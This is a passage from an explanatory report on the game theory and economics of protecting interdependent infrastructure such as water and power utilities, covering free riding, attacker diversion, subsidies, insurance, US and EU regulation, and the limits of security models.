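If there are 50 owners, one that expects none of the others to invest in protection would pay almost nothing for its own, because it is almost certain to suffer a loss that spreads from one of the other 49.

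Tipping occurs when a few investors make it worthwhile for the rest to invest too. An owner with *k* unprotected neighbours invests if the cost is below p(1 − q)^k L. With ten owners and a cost of 100, this holds when at most six of the others are unprotected, so once any three owners invest, the other seven will follow. At a cost of 150, the last three invest only once the other seven have, and at 190 the last one invests only once the other nine have.

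When owners have different costs, they can also invest one after another. Suppose protection costs five owners 135, 140, 155, 175 and 195. At first none of them invests, because an owner with four unprotected neighbours does so only if the cost is below 131. If the first owner's cost falls to 130, it invests. The second then has three unprotected neighbours and a threshold of 146, so it invests too, which raises the third owner's threshold to 162, and so on until all five are protected. That drop of 5 in one owner's cost reduces their total expected cost from about 2,376 to 795. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for such cascades among owners who differ. *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, also by Heal and Kunreuther, shows that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to win over.

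Owners can also fail to coordinate when they value being connected. In *How do you defend a network?*, Dziubiński and Goyal (2017) study a network in which each node decides whether to buy perfect protection before an attacker chooses which nodes to remove. Nodes that remain connected share a value that grows faster than their number.

For example, suppose a connected group is worth the square of its size, and two linked hubs each serve four outer nodes. The whole network is worth 100, or 10 per node. If protection costs 8 and removing a node costs the attacker 20, the attacker attacks only unprotected hubs. A hub that protects itself while the other doesn't ends up in a group of five, where its share is 5, less than the 8 it spent. Each hub therefore protects itself only if it expects the other to do so. If both do, the network is worth 84 after costs. If neither does, the attacker removes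 both and leaves eight isolated nodes worth 8 in total. In a similar network of 100 nodes, the better outcome can be worth 100 times as much as the worse one, and Dziubiński and Goyal prove that this ratio has no upper limit.

### When one owner's protection replaces another's

In Kunreuther and Heal's game, an owner has more reason to invest in security when others do. Vaccination can work the other way, because if everyone else is vaccinated, nobody can infect the last person, who then has no reason to get the vaccine. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from protection that others provide.

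Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, describe a case in which everyone's risk depends only on total spending. The owner that can provide security most cheaply then pays for all of it, and stops when one more unit is no longer worth its cost to that owner alone.

Suppose ten utilities share a monitoring centre, and each expects to lose 100/(1 + *x*) if total spending is *x*. The utility that can provide monitoring most cheaply spends 9, and the ten utilities' combined losses and spending come to 109. Spending about 31 would reduce that sum to its minimum, 62. The other nine utilities would get most of the benefit of the extra spending but have no reason to contribute.

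One owner's protection can make its neighbours more or less likely to protect themselves, depending on what that protection blocks. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, study this in a very large network with random links, where infected owners can infect their neighbours. They compare two extremes: strong protection, which blocks both direct attacks and infection from neighbours, and weak protection, which lowers the risk of a direct attack but leaves the owner just as exposed to its neighbours.

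A waterworks whose own generators can run all its pumps has close to strong protection against a grid failure. A waterworks that changes the passwords on its controllers but trusts every connection from the power company has weak protection.

With strong protection, each new investor lowers the risk to everyone else, so the next owner has less reason to invest. In the only equilibrium, some owners invest and the rest free ride. With weak protection, an owner gains more from investing when its neighbours are also protected, because it is then less likely to suffer the loss despite its own investment. Either everyone invests or nobody does, and for some costs both outcomes are equilibria.

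The price of anarchy for strong protection is

c ÷ the lowest possible value of [γc + h(γ)L]

where *γ* is the share of owners that invest and h(γ) is the share that become infected as a result. The top of the fraction is *c* because, in equilibrium, the investors pay *c* and the risk to the others has settled at exactly the level where they also expect to lose *c*. For weak protection, when the cost is high enough for nobody investing to be an equilibrium, the ratio is

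h(0)L ÷ [c + h(1)L]

or 1 if that is larger. It compares a network with no protection to one where everyone is protected.

Lelarge and Bolot's figures use an average of ten links per owner, a 1% chance of a direct loss, and a 50% chance of infection from each infected neighbour. The following results come from solving their equations for a loss of 1000, a protection cost of 100, and protection that removes all the direct risk.

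| | Strong protection | Weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| Owners that invest in equilibrium | 81% | 0% |
| Share that would be best for all owners together | 86% | 100% |
| Average cost in equilibrium | 100 | 993 |
| Lowest possible average cost | 90 | 100 |
| Price of anarchy | 1.1 | 9.9 |

With strong protection, the owners could save at most the cost of protecting a few scattered owners by cooperating. In a less contagious network, they could safely leave more owners unprotected, so free riding wastes more. If the chance of infection from each neighbour falls from 50% to 20%, the price of anarchy rises to 1.3.

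With weak protection, whether separate owners spend too little depends on how much of the network an epidemic reaches and how cheap protection is compared with the loss. In one example, almost everyone becomes infected if nobody invests, but an owner would never pay more than 10 for protection because it removes only a 1% risk of losing 1000. If protection costs 5, there is one equilibrium where everyone invests and another where nobody does, and the second costs the owners about 199 times as much as the first.

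Lelarge and Bolot also found that better protection can lead fewer owners to buy it. In the example, if protection cuts the chance of infection from each neighbour to 10%, nearly all owners buy it, because infection still spreads and more protected owners are needed to contain it. If protection cuts that chance to zero, 81% buy it, because the rest can rely on the others. Owners are still better off with perfect protection, since their average cost is 100 instead of 124.

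### Sending the attacker next door

In all these contagion games, the chance of a direct attack is fixed. In the ten-town example, however, each town that took its controllers offline made the towns still online more likely targets. Protection then harms others instead of helping them, and owners may buy too much of it.

For example, suppose an attacker will strike one of two unconnected utilities, causing a loss of 1000. Protection costs 300 and halves the chance that a strike succeeds. The attacker picks the less protected utility, or either with equal probability if they are equally protected.

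| Expected cost to one utility | The other isn't protected | The other is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Not protected | 500 | 1000 |
| Protected | 300 | 550 |

Each utility buys protection whatever the other does, so both pay 550 instead of the 500 they would pay if neither bought it. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here the owners would do better to agree not to invest. If protection always stopped the attack, both would pay 300 and the spending would be worthwhile.

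In networks that pass on failures, an owner's security spending has both this negative externality and a benefit to neighbours. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models owners who each choose their probability of being immune to an infection that spreads through those who aren't. When attacks are random, owners invest too little in symmetric networks, where all have equivalent positions. That can change if the attacker sees their choices, depending on how much it costs to concentrate on one target.

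In their example, two linked owners each choose a reported immunity of 0.66, although 0.63 would be best for the two together. The printed cost functions give an equilibrium of about 0.71, so the excess is larger than reported. Solving the example for random attacks, and again without the link, shows how the two externalities oppose each other.

| Are the owners linked? | How the attacker chooses | Immunity each owner chooses | Best immunity for both | Extra cost from separate decisions |
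|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | At random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| No | After seeing their protection | 0.73 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Yes | At random | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1% |
| Yes | After seeing their protection | 0.71 | 0.63 | 4% |

Without a link, an owner's protection affects the other only by diverting the attack toward it. With a link, protecting one owner also protects the other, which raises the best level of spending and brings it closer to what the owners choose. If it costs the attacker 12 times as much to concentrate on one of the linked owners, the owners choose 0.60 and invest too little again. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that owners always invest too little in highly symmetric networks when this cost is high enough.

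De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model, where owners share confidential information with their contacts. If the attacker is strategic, owners overinvest when they depend little on one another, either because they have few contacts or because information seldom spreads. When they depend more on one another, they may underinvest.

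Discussions of infrastructure security often combine two different situations. Minnesota's waterworks had similar controllers but weren't connected to one another, so if the attackers look for easy targets, a town that protects itself mostly moves the risk to other towns. But an attacker who disables a substation that powers several towns' pumps also stops their water, so the owner's spending on protection benefits customers who don't pay for it.

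### Who protects the hub?

A single planner might concentrate the defence on a hub. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, study one designer who chooses both the network and its protection, against an attacker whose forces can move on from a node they capture. A star with all the protection at its centre is the best, or nearly the best, of the connected designs when the network is large.

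Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015), in *Conflict and Networks*, use an example with equal resources on both sides to show why defending one hub can be better than splitting the defence between two. In a star network with a fully defended centre, the centre survives with probability 1/2, and almost the whole network survives with it. If the designer splits the defence between two hubs, an attacker who takes one can turn all its forces on the other. The whole network then survives with probability 1/4, half of it survives with probability 1/4, and nothing survives with probability 1/2. If a network's value is the square of the number of connected nodes, the star keeps about 50% of its value on average and the two-hub network about 31%.

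This result doesn't carry over to separate owners, because the hub's owner would pay alone for protection that benefits everyone. In Dziubiński and Goyal's model, a star of ten nodes is worth 100. The hub's owner receives 10 of that, so won't pay 12 to protect the hub. The attacker then removes it, leaving nine isolated nodes worth 9 in total. Protecting the hub would have left 88 after costs.

But a star network can lead to too much protection. In *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal let the attacker infect one node, and the infection spreads until protected nodes stop it. They find that at some protection costs, every node protects itself even though it would be best to protect only the hub.

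If protection costs 3 per node in the ten-node star, protecting only the hub means losing one outer node and leaves a value of 78 after costs, compared with 70 if every node is protected. But an outer node that expects to be attacked gains 6 by protecting itself, since its share of the surviving network is 9. The attacker then targets another outer node, which does the same, until all ten nodes are protected.

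This chain works only if the outer nodes can predict the target. If the attacker picks one of the nine at random, each expects to lose only 1 (a one-in-nine chance of losing 9), so it won't pay 3 for protection. *Contagion Risk and Network Design* (Cerdeiro, Dziubinski and Goyal, 2015), an earlier version of the work, found overprotection when security is cheap and underprotection when it is expensive. The overprotection disappeared when attacks were random.

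### What do utilities actually spend?

These theoretical results give reasons for both too little and too much spending. Officials often treat underinvestment as a fact. The US *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* of 2003, which Lelarge and Bolot quote, called for government action where "market failures result in under-investment in cybersecurity". That is a principle for when to intervene, and it doesn't measure how much anyone spends.

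The best evidence in the infrastructure cases is indirect. When Zonouz's group warned the owners of exposed controllers, about 30% of the devices came offline. At least some of those owners probably hadn't known about the exposure or had misjudged the risk. Free riding doesn't explain why they acted, because a warning doesn't change who benefits from protection. The owners of the other 70% may have ignored a risk to their neighbours, but they may also have lacked money or staff, or decided that remote access was worth the risk.

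Huston, the Minnesota wastewater operator who did without remote monitoring, avoided the risk while spending little on security. A survey that compared only security budgets might wrongly classify his plant as underinvesting.

To show that utilities spend too little in the economists' sense, a study would have to compare the cost of extra protection with the total loss it prevents, including losses to other networks and their customers. It would have to subtract from that total any losses the protection shifts to other utilities. A low budget or a successful break-in doesn't prove underspending. Some break-ins will happen even at the best level of spending, because stopping them would cost more than the damage they do.

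The evidence of weak security is strongest for small, scattered water systems, where the risk of attacks spreading between owners gives the least reason to expect underspending. Models with a strategic attacker predict that these owners might even spend too much if they fully understood their risk. Many of their controllers stayed exposed, which suggests that ignorance, lack of staff or a failure to count customers' losses matters more there than free riding on other utilities. Comparing water companies with power companies, which face mandatory security requirements, wouldn't show whether separate owners spend too little, because a rule can raise spending whether or not it was too low before.

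## Can rules, subsidies or insurance make owners protect one another?

Economists usually recommend paying an owner for the benefit its protection gives others. In the earlier example of ten utilities sharing a monitoring centre, the utility that runs the centre buys 9 units of monitoring, although 31 would be best for the group. At 31 units, one more would save each utility about 0.10, or about 0.90 for the other nine together. If a government pays 0.90 towards each unit, the utility running the centre pays only 0.10 and keeps buying until it reaches 31.

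The subsidy costs about 28. A levy of 3.1 on each of the other nine owners would cover it and still leave them better off, because their expected losses would fall from 10 to 3.2 each. But any one of them would do better by refusing to pay. The rest would then want 29 units, so the refuser would expect to lose 3.3 and pay no levy, compared with a combined loss and levy of 6.2 if it took part.

A much smaller subsidy can be enough where one owner's investment persuades others to invest. In the earlier case of five owners with different costs, paying 5 to one of them led all five to invest and saved the group about 1,580. But where protection mostly diverts the attacker to another owner, as with the two unconnected utilities, a subsidy can do harm, and the correct policy is to tax protection. A government therefore needs to know which situation it faces before offering a subsidy.

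### Why an owner would stay out

Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no scheme of taxes and rewards can guarantee the best level of investment in every network while also paying for itself and keeping every owner willing to take part. This is because an owner that stays out still benefits from the protection the others buy.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a power company supplies a water company and a telephone company. Protection costs the power company 30 per unit, and if it buys *x* units, each of the three companies expects to lose 100e^(−x). Extra protection therefore reduces each company's expected loss at a rate equal to the loss itself. The power company alone would stop buying when its expected loss is 30. If the three decided together, they would continue until each expected to lose 10.

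| Who takes part | Power company's spending | Expected loss to each company | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.1 | 30 | 126.1 |
| Power company and one other | 56.9 | 15 | 101.9 |
| All three | 69.1 | 10 | 99.1 |

When all three owners join the scheme, the power company's own cost rises from 66.1 to 79.1, so it needs a payment of 13 to take part. The other two each gain 20, but neither will pay more than 5. If one of them stayed out while the remaining two continued the scheme, it would lose 15 and pay nothing, and joining would only reduce that loss to 10. Together they will pay at most 10, which is 3 less than the power company needs.

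The power company could threaten to buy no extra protection unless both partners join. This threat is empty, because if one refuses, the power company and the other partner would still gain 9 by making a deal.

Naghizadeh and Liu examine two well-known schemes that each meet only two of the three aims. In the Pivotal mechanism, each owner pays the cost that its participation adds for the others, or receives the amount it saves them. The power company's participation saves the others 20 each, so it receives 40. In the Externality mechanism, each owner pays a price for every unit of protection equal to its own benefit from the last unit, which here is 10.

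| Scheme | Power company receives | Each other company pays | Money needed from outside | Other companies' cost if they join | Their cost if they stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 40 | 2.2 | 35.7 | 12.2 | 15 |
| Externality | 46 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 15 |

The Externality mechanism balances its budget, but the water and telephone companies would pay 33, more than the 30 they lose with no scheme. A government could instead make each of them pay 6.5. All three companies would then be at least as well off as before, but this depends on none of them being able to refuse.

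One advantage of the Externality mechanism is that the regulator doesn't need to know each owner's risks. In the version that Naghizadeh and Liu published in 2013, every owner proposes a spending plan for the whole group and a set of prices. The regulator adopts the average plan, and the taxes penalise owners whose plans disagree. How the owners would agree on a plan remains an open question. The 2013 paper assumes that something outside the mechanism makes owners take part, such as a government refusing to do business with anyone who stays out.

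Voluntary schemes can work in some networks, such as those where protection is cheap enough and every owner depends more on the others' spending than on its own. Each owner can then spend on protection in return for the others doing the same, and one that leaves may find that the others stop spending. But in simulations where owners relied mainly on their own protection, the schemes needed less outside money only as owners became less dependent on one another, which also left them less to gain from cooperating.

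A group of owners can limit some kinds of help to its members, which makes staying out less attractive. Utilities, for example, could lend repair crews or spare transformers only to those that pay in. They couldn't do the same with a firewall that keeps an intruder out of a shared network, because it protects everyone on the network.

### Insurance

Insurance can weaken an owner's reason to protect itself. In the two-owner game from the previous section, suppose an owner faces a 20% chance of a direct loss of 1000 and its partner is already protected. Without insurance, the owner would pay up to 200 for protection. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges the same premium whether or not the owner is protected, protection saves the owner nothing and it won't buy any. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer covers only 80% of the loss, the owner will pay up to 40 for protection.

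An insurer that can inspect its customers can charge 200 to an unprotected owner and, ignoring overheads, nothing to a protected one. The owner is then willing to pay up to 200 for protection again, the same as without insurance, because the premium reflects only the claims this owner would make. It leaves out the loss of 100 that the partner can expect if the owner stays unprotected.

One insurer covering both owners would count that loss too. The owners otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, but the insurer would save 300 in claims when the second owner protects itself, so it could offer a discount large enough to make both invest at a cost of 240. But a rival that doesn't insure the partner would offer an unprotected owner cover for 200, leaving that owner 40 better off. The arrangement therefore works only if the insurer has a monopoly or the law stops owners from shopping around.

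Inspection also costs money, and the owners with the highest risks are the most eager to buy insurance. Controllers exposed to the internet are unusually easy to check. Zonouz's group found thousands of them by scanning the internet, and an insurer could do the same before setting a premium. Checking whether a utility's staff know how to run the pumps by hand would cost more.

Liability would deal with the missing 100 directly by making an owner compensate others for losses that pass through it, but it is difficult to prove where an intrusion came from. A softer version, which Naghizadeh and Liu's 2013 paper also describes, penalises an owner after an incident only if it had spent less than a set level of "due care". This is close to a minimum standard, except that compliance is checked only after an incident.

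### Minimum standards

How much enforcement a standard needs depends on what protection costs. In the two-owner game, when protection costs 190, trust is enough to get both owners to invest, so a rule that each expects the other to follow may need no inspections. When protection costs 240, each owner can save 40 by evading the rule. If inspectors visit one owner in ten each year, the fine must exceed 400 to make evasion unprofitable.

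A standard that covers only some owners can also start tipping. In the earlier ten-owner example, binding any three owners is enough if protection costs 100. This works only if a failure at one owner can spread to the rest. If the owners are linked only by facing the same attacker, a rule for large utilities may push attacks towards the small ones it exempts.

A single security standard wastes money when owners face different risks. Suppose one waterworks supplies cooling water to a power station and another serves a village. If a waterworks spends *x* on security, the expected total losses are 900/(1 + *x*) for the first and 100/(1 + *x*) for the second. Each owner considers only a quarter of these losses, because its customers bear the rest.

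| Rule | Spending by the first | Spending by the second | Total losses and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4 | 98 |
| The level that suits the first, for both | 29 | 29 | 91 |
| The best single level for both | 21 | 21 | 87 |
| A separate level for each | 29 | 9 | 78 |

Even the best single level achieves only about half of the possible saving. It also makes the village waterworks spend five times as much as before, and the village's combined losses and spending go up. Small utilities can therefore be right to object to a uniform rule, even when it is an improvement overall.

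### Rules for one sector at a time

US water utilities briefly had a rule of this kind. On March 3, 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states that existing regulations already required them to check the cybersecurity of control equipment when they audited public water systems. Three states sued, along with the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July. The EPA rescinded it in October but still encouraged states to do the checks voluntarily (Fox, 2023, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*). AWWA (2023) called for strong cybersecurity measures but said that the audits "are not the right tool for the job".

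A 2018 law still requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks. About 90% of utilities, including Braham's, are smaller than that, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) from FDD, a Washington research institute. Compliance among the larger utilities is also patchy. In May 2024, the EPA reported that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic requirements of the law, for instance by leaving out parts of the assessment. The inspected systems weren't a random sample, so the figure may not hold for the whole sector.

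The July 2026 attacks revived the argument over regulating water utilities. On August 10, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let the EPA order utilities to fix weaknesses it finds and require cybersecurity evaluations at large utilities. Lawmakers had resisted minimum standards for most of two decades because they did not want to burden the smallest systems, according to *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026). Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, argued that utilities needed more resources.

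The industry prefers a body of its own, and AWWA asked Congress to set up an independent organisation to write minimum requirements under EPA oversight. FDD reports that these would mainly cover utilities serving 3,300 people or more, so this proposal too would leave out most towns like Braham. That may be reasonable if small towns get help instead, as CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) recommends.

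So far the government has mostly offered help. On August 31, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that gives utilities free security services from government and private firms. That day the EPA also announced nearly $12 million in grants to help ten midsize and large drinking water systems deal with extreme weather and cyberattacks, according to Smart Cities Dive. Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems (Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*), and the EPA grants would come to about $1,600 each if split among all of them.

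The best evidence on what help small utilities will accept comes from a year-long pilot that the Department of Agriculture finished in 2025. It added cybersecurity to an existing programme of travelling advisers for rural water systems. The advisers carried out 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts. FDD reports that utilities were most willing to engage when the help came in person and in plain language. The pilot did not measure whether the help prevented break-ins. Versions of the Farm Bill in both the House and the Senate would make such teams permanent.

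Limiting warnings to members has worked badly in the water sector. Its information-sharing centre charges dues, and only 1% of community drinking water systems belong to it. Sending a warning to one more utility costs almost nothing, so excluding those that can't pay saves little and leaves them exposed.

None of these measures for water requires a utility to work out what its failure would do to a power station or a telephone exchange. The North American electricity grid has much stronger rules, but they also mainly concern the grid itself. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-funded body, writes the standards. In the United States, a federal regulator approves them and violators face fines. The cybersecurity standards sort control systems into high, medium and low impact, with stricter duties for the higher categories. This avoids the waste of a uniform rule,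 but the criteria are electrical, such as the size of a power plant or the voltage of a substation, so a substation that supplies a city's water pumps isn't put in a higher category for that reason.

Gas is a partial exception. In February 2021, power cuts in Texas stopped gas facilities that supplied power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. The emergency standards now require grid operators' plans to identify the gas facilities that matter most to the grid and give them priority for power when cutting demand. The rule covers gas facilities' dependence on electricity only because their failure also harms the grid.

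### Rules that cover several sectors

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in 2022, covers organisations across sectors. Once its final rule takes effect, they will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule was due in October 2025. It went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, CISA can require reports only from federal civilian agencies and must rely on voluntary reports from everyone else.

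Reporting an attack also creates an externality, because the victim does the paperwork and risks embarrassment while the benefit goes to whoever the attacker would have tried next. Since different sectors use the same controllers, a report from one can protect another. But the reporting rule covers incidents that have already happened, and doesn't require operators to identify which other services would stop if theirs did.

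In many comments on the proposed rule, people asked for a narrower scope and a better fit with existing duties. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes how a government panel heard that one incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline. National cyber director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into making the new rule fit, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

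The European Union has two broader laws, both from 2022. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, water and telecommunications. They must take security measures proportionate to their size, their exposure and the harm an incident would do to society. These measures must limit the effects of incidents on their customers and on other services. The organisations must also manage risks from their direct suppliers. For the most important organisations, governments must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

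NIS2 therefore requires an operator to count some of the harm it does to others, which is more than the American water and grid rules do, but it leaves the operator and its national regulator to decide how much that harm should count. Adoption has also been slow. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they hadn't fully done so.

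The directive on the resilience of critical entities comes closest to the models in how it treats interdependence. It covers 11 sectors and all kinds of hazard, from sabotage to floods. Governments must assess how much the sectors depend on one another, and must consider how much other sectors depend on an operator when deciding whether it is critical. Each critical operator must then assess how much other sectors depend on its service and how much it depends on theirs. These assessments could supply some of the coefficients used in the games, if operators and governments were willing to share them.

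The directive requires critical operators to take proportionate steps to stay resilient, and it allows governments to give them money where the public interest justifies it. In the three-owner example, this money could cover the missing 3, but each government decides whether to pay. Member states had until July 17, 2026 to identify their critical operators, which then have nine months from notification to complete a first risk assessment. Operators notified in the summer of 2026 have until the spring of 2027.

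## How far can operators trust these models?

An operator using one of these models relies on assumptions about its own staff, its neighbours' equipment and the attacker. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, checked the assumptions about attackers in 80 papers. They had the impression that cybersecurity practitioners rarely use game theory, and wanted to know why.

The review's papers came from Google Scholar searches on topics such as intrusion detection, honeypots and long, stealthy intrusions. For each topic, the review took recent work from 2017 to 2022 and the most cited work of any date. Removing duplicates and papers outside its scope cut the total from 147 to 80. No search term mentioned power, water or gas, so the review mostly concerns the cyber layer. It also included no survey of practitioners, and its claim that the models are scarcely used is qualified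 with "to our knowledge".

Collins and colleagues sorted their verdicts into good, bad and ugly. The good was that every approach gives a defender at least partial guidance. The bad was that the guidance is often incomplete. A model of moving target defence may show how much time a system should spend in each configuration but not how often to switch, and few models include a way to update their numbers as conditions change. The ugly was uncertainty about who the attackers are, what they want and what they can do. About three-quarters of the models have exactly two players, and nearly all assume that the defender knows every action open to the attacker, an assumption Collins and colleagues call incompatible with a stealthy attack.

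### Numbers that only the attacker knows

A defender who wants to use an equilibrium as a plan has to calculate it in advance, using numbers for both itself and the attacker. Economists usually treat an equilibrium as a prediction of where players will settle, which doesn't require anyone to calculate it first.

Collins and colleagues reproduce a small game from the early work on intrusion detection. Each day an attacker either attacks or waits, and a detection system either raises an alarm or stays quiet. The defender loses 1 when the alarm sounds, whether or not there is an attack, and loses 5 from a missed attack. The attacker gains 5 from a missed attack and loses 1 if the alarm sounds.

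In equilibrium the alarm sounds on five days in six, because at that rate the attacker gains nothing on average by attacking. This rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If a missed attack were worth 1 to the attacker instead of 5, the alarm would sound on half the days. The defender's own costs, which it could measure, affect only how often the attacker attacks.

Still, knowing the attacker's payoffs may help the defender less than this suggests. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker can raise the alarm every day at a cost of 1, which is also its average cost in equilibrium. Knowing the payoffs helps only if the defender can commit to an alarm rate that the attacker sees. If it commits to raising the alarm on slightly more than five days in six, the attacker stays away and the defender's average cost falls to about 0.83.

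### Schedules for airports and patrols

Game theory has a better record in physical security. *Deployed ARMOR protection* describes ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles airport has used since August 2007 to choose at random which inbound roads get checkpoints and which routes the dog patrols take. It solves a Stackelberg game in which the defender is unsure what type of attacker it faces. Staff can override the schedule, and the program warns them if their changes make it too predictable. The US air marshals began using a similar scheduler in 2009, as did the Coast Guard in 2011 for its patrols in Boston harbour.

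Most of the evidence that these schedules work concerns money saved. Course slides from Harvard (2022), citing cost-benefit papers, credit the airport program with saving $30 million and the Coast Guard's with saving $35 million. They add that "impact evaluation is complicated". The airport and air marshal programs each needed six months of evaluation. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) warns that the usual computer science tests, such as timing the software or proving its answer optimal, may be largely irrelevant to whether a deployed system reduces risk.

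Operators also can't reliably judge a model by counting attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose an airport faces a 5% chance of an attack each year, and a better schedule cuts this to 2.5%. The chance of going 20 years without an attack rises from 36% to 60%, so even that long without an attack would be weak evidence that the schedule worked.

Attacks on water systems are more frequent, as July 2026 showed, so researchers could learn more by counting them. In a trial, they could offer help to randomly chosen exposed systems and compare break-ins there with break-ins at the rest. But if attackers moved on to the systems without help, as in the ten-town example, the trial would show a large benefit even though the total number of break-ins hadn't changed.

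An airport's scheduling problem is also simpler than a utility's. One agency controls all the checkpoints, the roads are easy to list, and a breach at one checkpoint doesn't shut down the others. Patrols are easy to move, so staff can follow a new random schedule every day. A water company can't move its firewalls like that, and some of its most important links run through equipment that belongs to the power company. But parts of its work resemble the airport's problem. If a crew can inspect three of the company's 12 remote sites each week, a random schedule weighted towards the most valuable sites is a sensible use of the theory, and the company can start without a map of its neighbours' systems.

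### Planning for the wrong attacker

Game theorists handle uncertainty about an opponent with games of incomplete information, also called Bayesian games. Each player has a private type, which might stand for its aims or skills. The others know only how likely each type is, and choose the plan that does best on average across the types.

Suppose the guard can protect either a substation worth 10 to the public or a pumping station worth 4, ignoring any dependence between them. A saboteur wants to do as much harm as possible. A publicity seeker values a successful strike on the pumping station at 9 and one on the substation at 3, because a town without water makes the news. Both types of attacker know the probability that the guard is at each site, but not where the guard is on a given night.

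| Plan | Nights at the substation | Public's loss if a saboteur comes | Public's loss if a publicity seeker comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against a saboteur | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Best against a publicity seeker | Just over 25% | 7.50 | 1.00 |

If the guard prepares for a publicity seeker but a saboteur attacks, the loss is 2.6 times what it would have been under the right plan. The opposite mistake has a similar ratio, 2.86 to 1, but adds only 1.86 to the loss. With these numbers, the guard should use the saboteur plan if at least two in seven attackers are saboteurs.

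This is the usual defence of models that assume a perfectly informed, malicious attacker. Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, argue that describing every possible attacker requires many assumptions that could be wrong, whereas preparing for the worst one guarantees a certain level of protection against any of them. In the table, losses under the saboteur plan never exceed 2.86, whatever the attacker's goal.

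The guarantee covers only the attacks on the defender's list. If nobody knew that a control link worth 6 to the public was also open to attack, the guard would never watch it, and a saboteur could cause a loss of 6 every time. Mistakes about what an attacker can do are therefore more dangerous here than mistakes about what the attacker wants. The CyGym simulations are consistent with this, since a single exploit unknown to the defender more than doubled the learned defence's losses.

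Worst-case planning also doesn't determine how much to spend on deterrence. In the build-attack-repair example, the network that was best against an attacker with average costs did worst on average when the attacker's true costs were either low or high. With a Bayesian game, the defender would have avoided that mistake by comparing the networks against both kinds of attacker. But Collins and colleagues found that Bayesian models of long intrusions typically allow for only two sets of attacker payoffs.

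### Attackers who make mistakes

Another approach keeps the attacker's aims fixed but lets it choose badly. In a quantal response model, better choices are more likely but not certain. The usual formula is

chance of choosing an option = e^(λ × gain from that option) ÷ sum of e^(λ × gain) over all options

λ measures how reliably the player picks the better option. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always choosing the best option. If one of two targets is worth 1 more than the other, an attacker with λ = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with λ = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. The Coast Guard's patrol schedules use a model of this kind.

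The next table returns to the guard facing a saboteur and works out the best plan for three values of λ.

| Attacker the guard plans for | Nights at the substation | Loss if the attacker is as expected | Loss if the attacker makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 71% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Makes many mistakes (λ = 0.3) | 82% | 2.70 | 3.28 |
| Chooses at random (λ = 0) | 100% | 2.00 | 4.00 |

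If the guard plans for an attacker who makes many mistakes, it gains 0.16 when that guess is right and loses 0.42 when the attacker makes none. The guard should therefore plan this way only if it is at least 72% sure of the guess. The gain could be larger in a game with many targets, but the operator would need observations of real attackers to estimate λ.

*Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities* uses behavior in a simulated intrusion to measure the biases of professional red teamers, who attack their clients' systems to test them. Red teamers may differ from criminals or foreign intelligence officers, who choose their own targets and can face real consequences.

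Defenders make mistakes too. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, apply the formula to a defender who divides a budget *R* between two sites. An attack on a site succeeds with probability e^(−money spent there), and the second site is worth *A* times as much as the first. The best plan makes the expected losses equal by giving the first site

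(R − ln A)/2

With a budget of 4 and two sites, the second worth twice as much as the first, the model assigns 1.65 to the first site and 2.35 to the second, for an expected loss of 0.19. An even split has an expected loss of 0.27. A defender choosing between these two plans with λ = 10, where λ measures how reliably the defender picks the better plan, does so only 69% of the time, which raises the average loss by 13%. Azim and Abdallah prove that the chance of choosing the best plan never falls as λ rises, but they leave the attacker's mistakes for later work.

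### Defenders who misjudge probabilities

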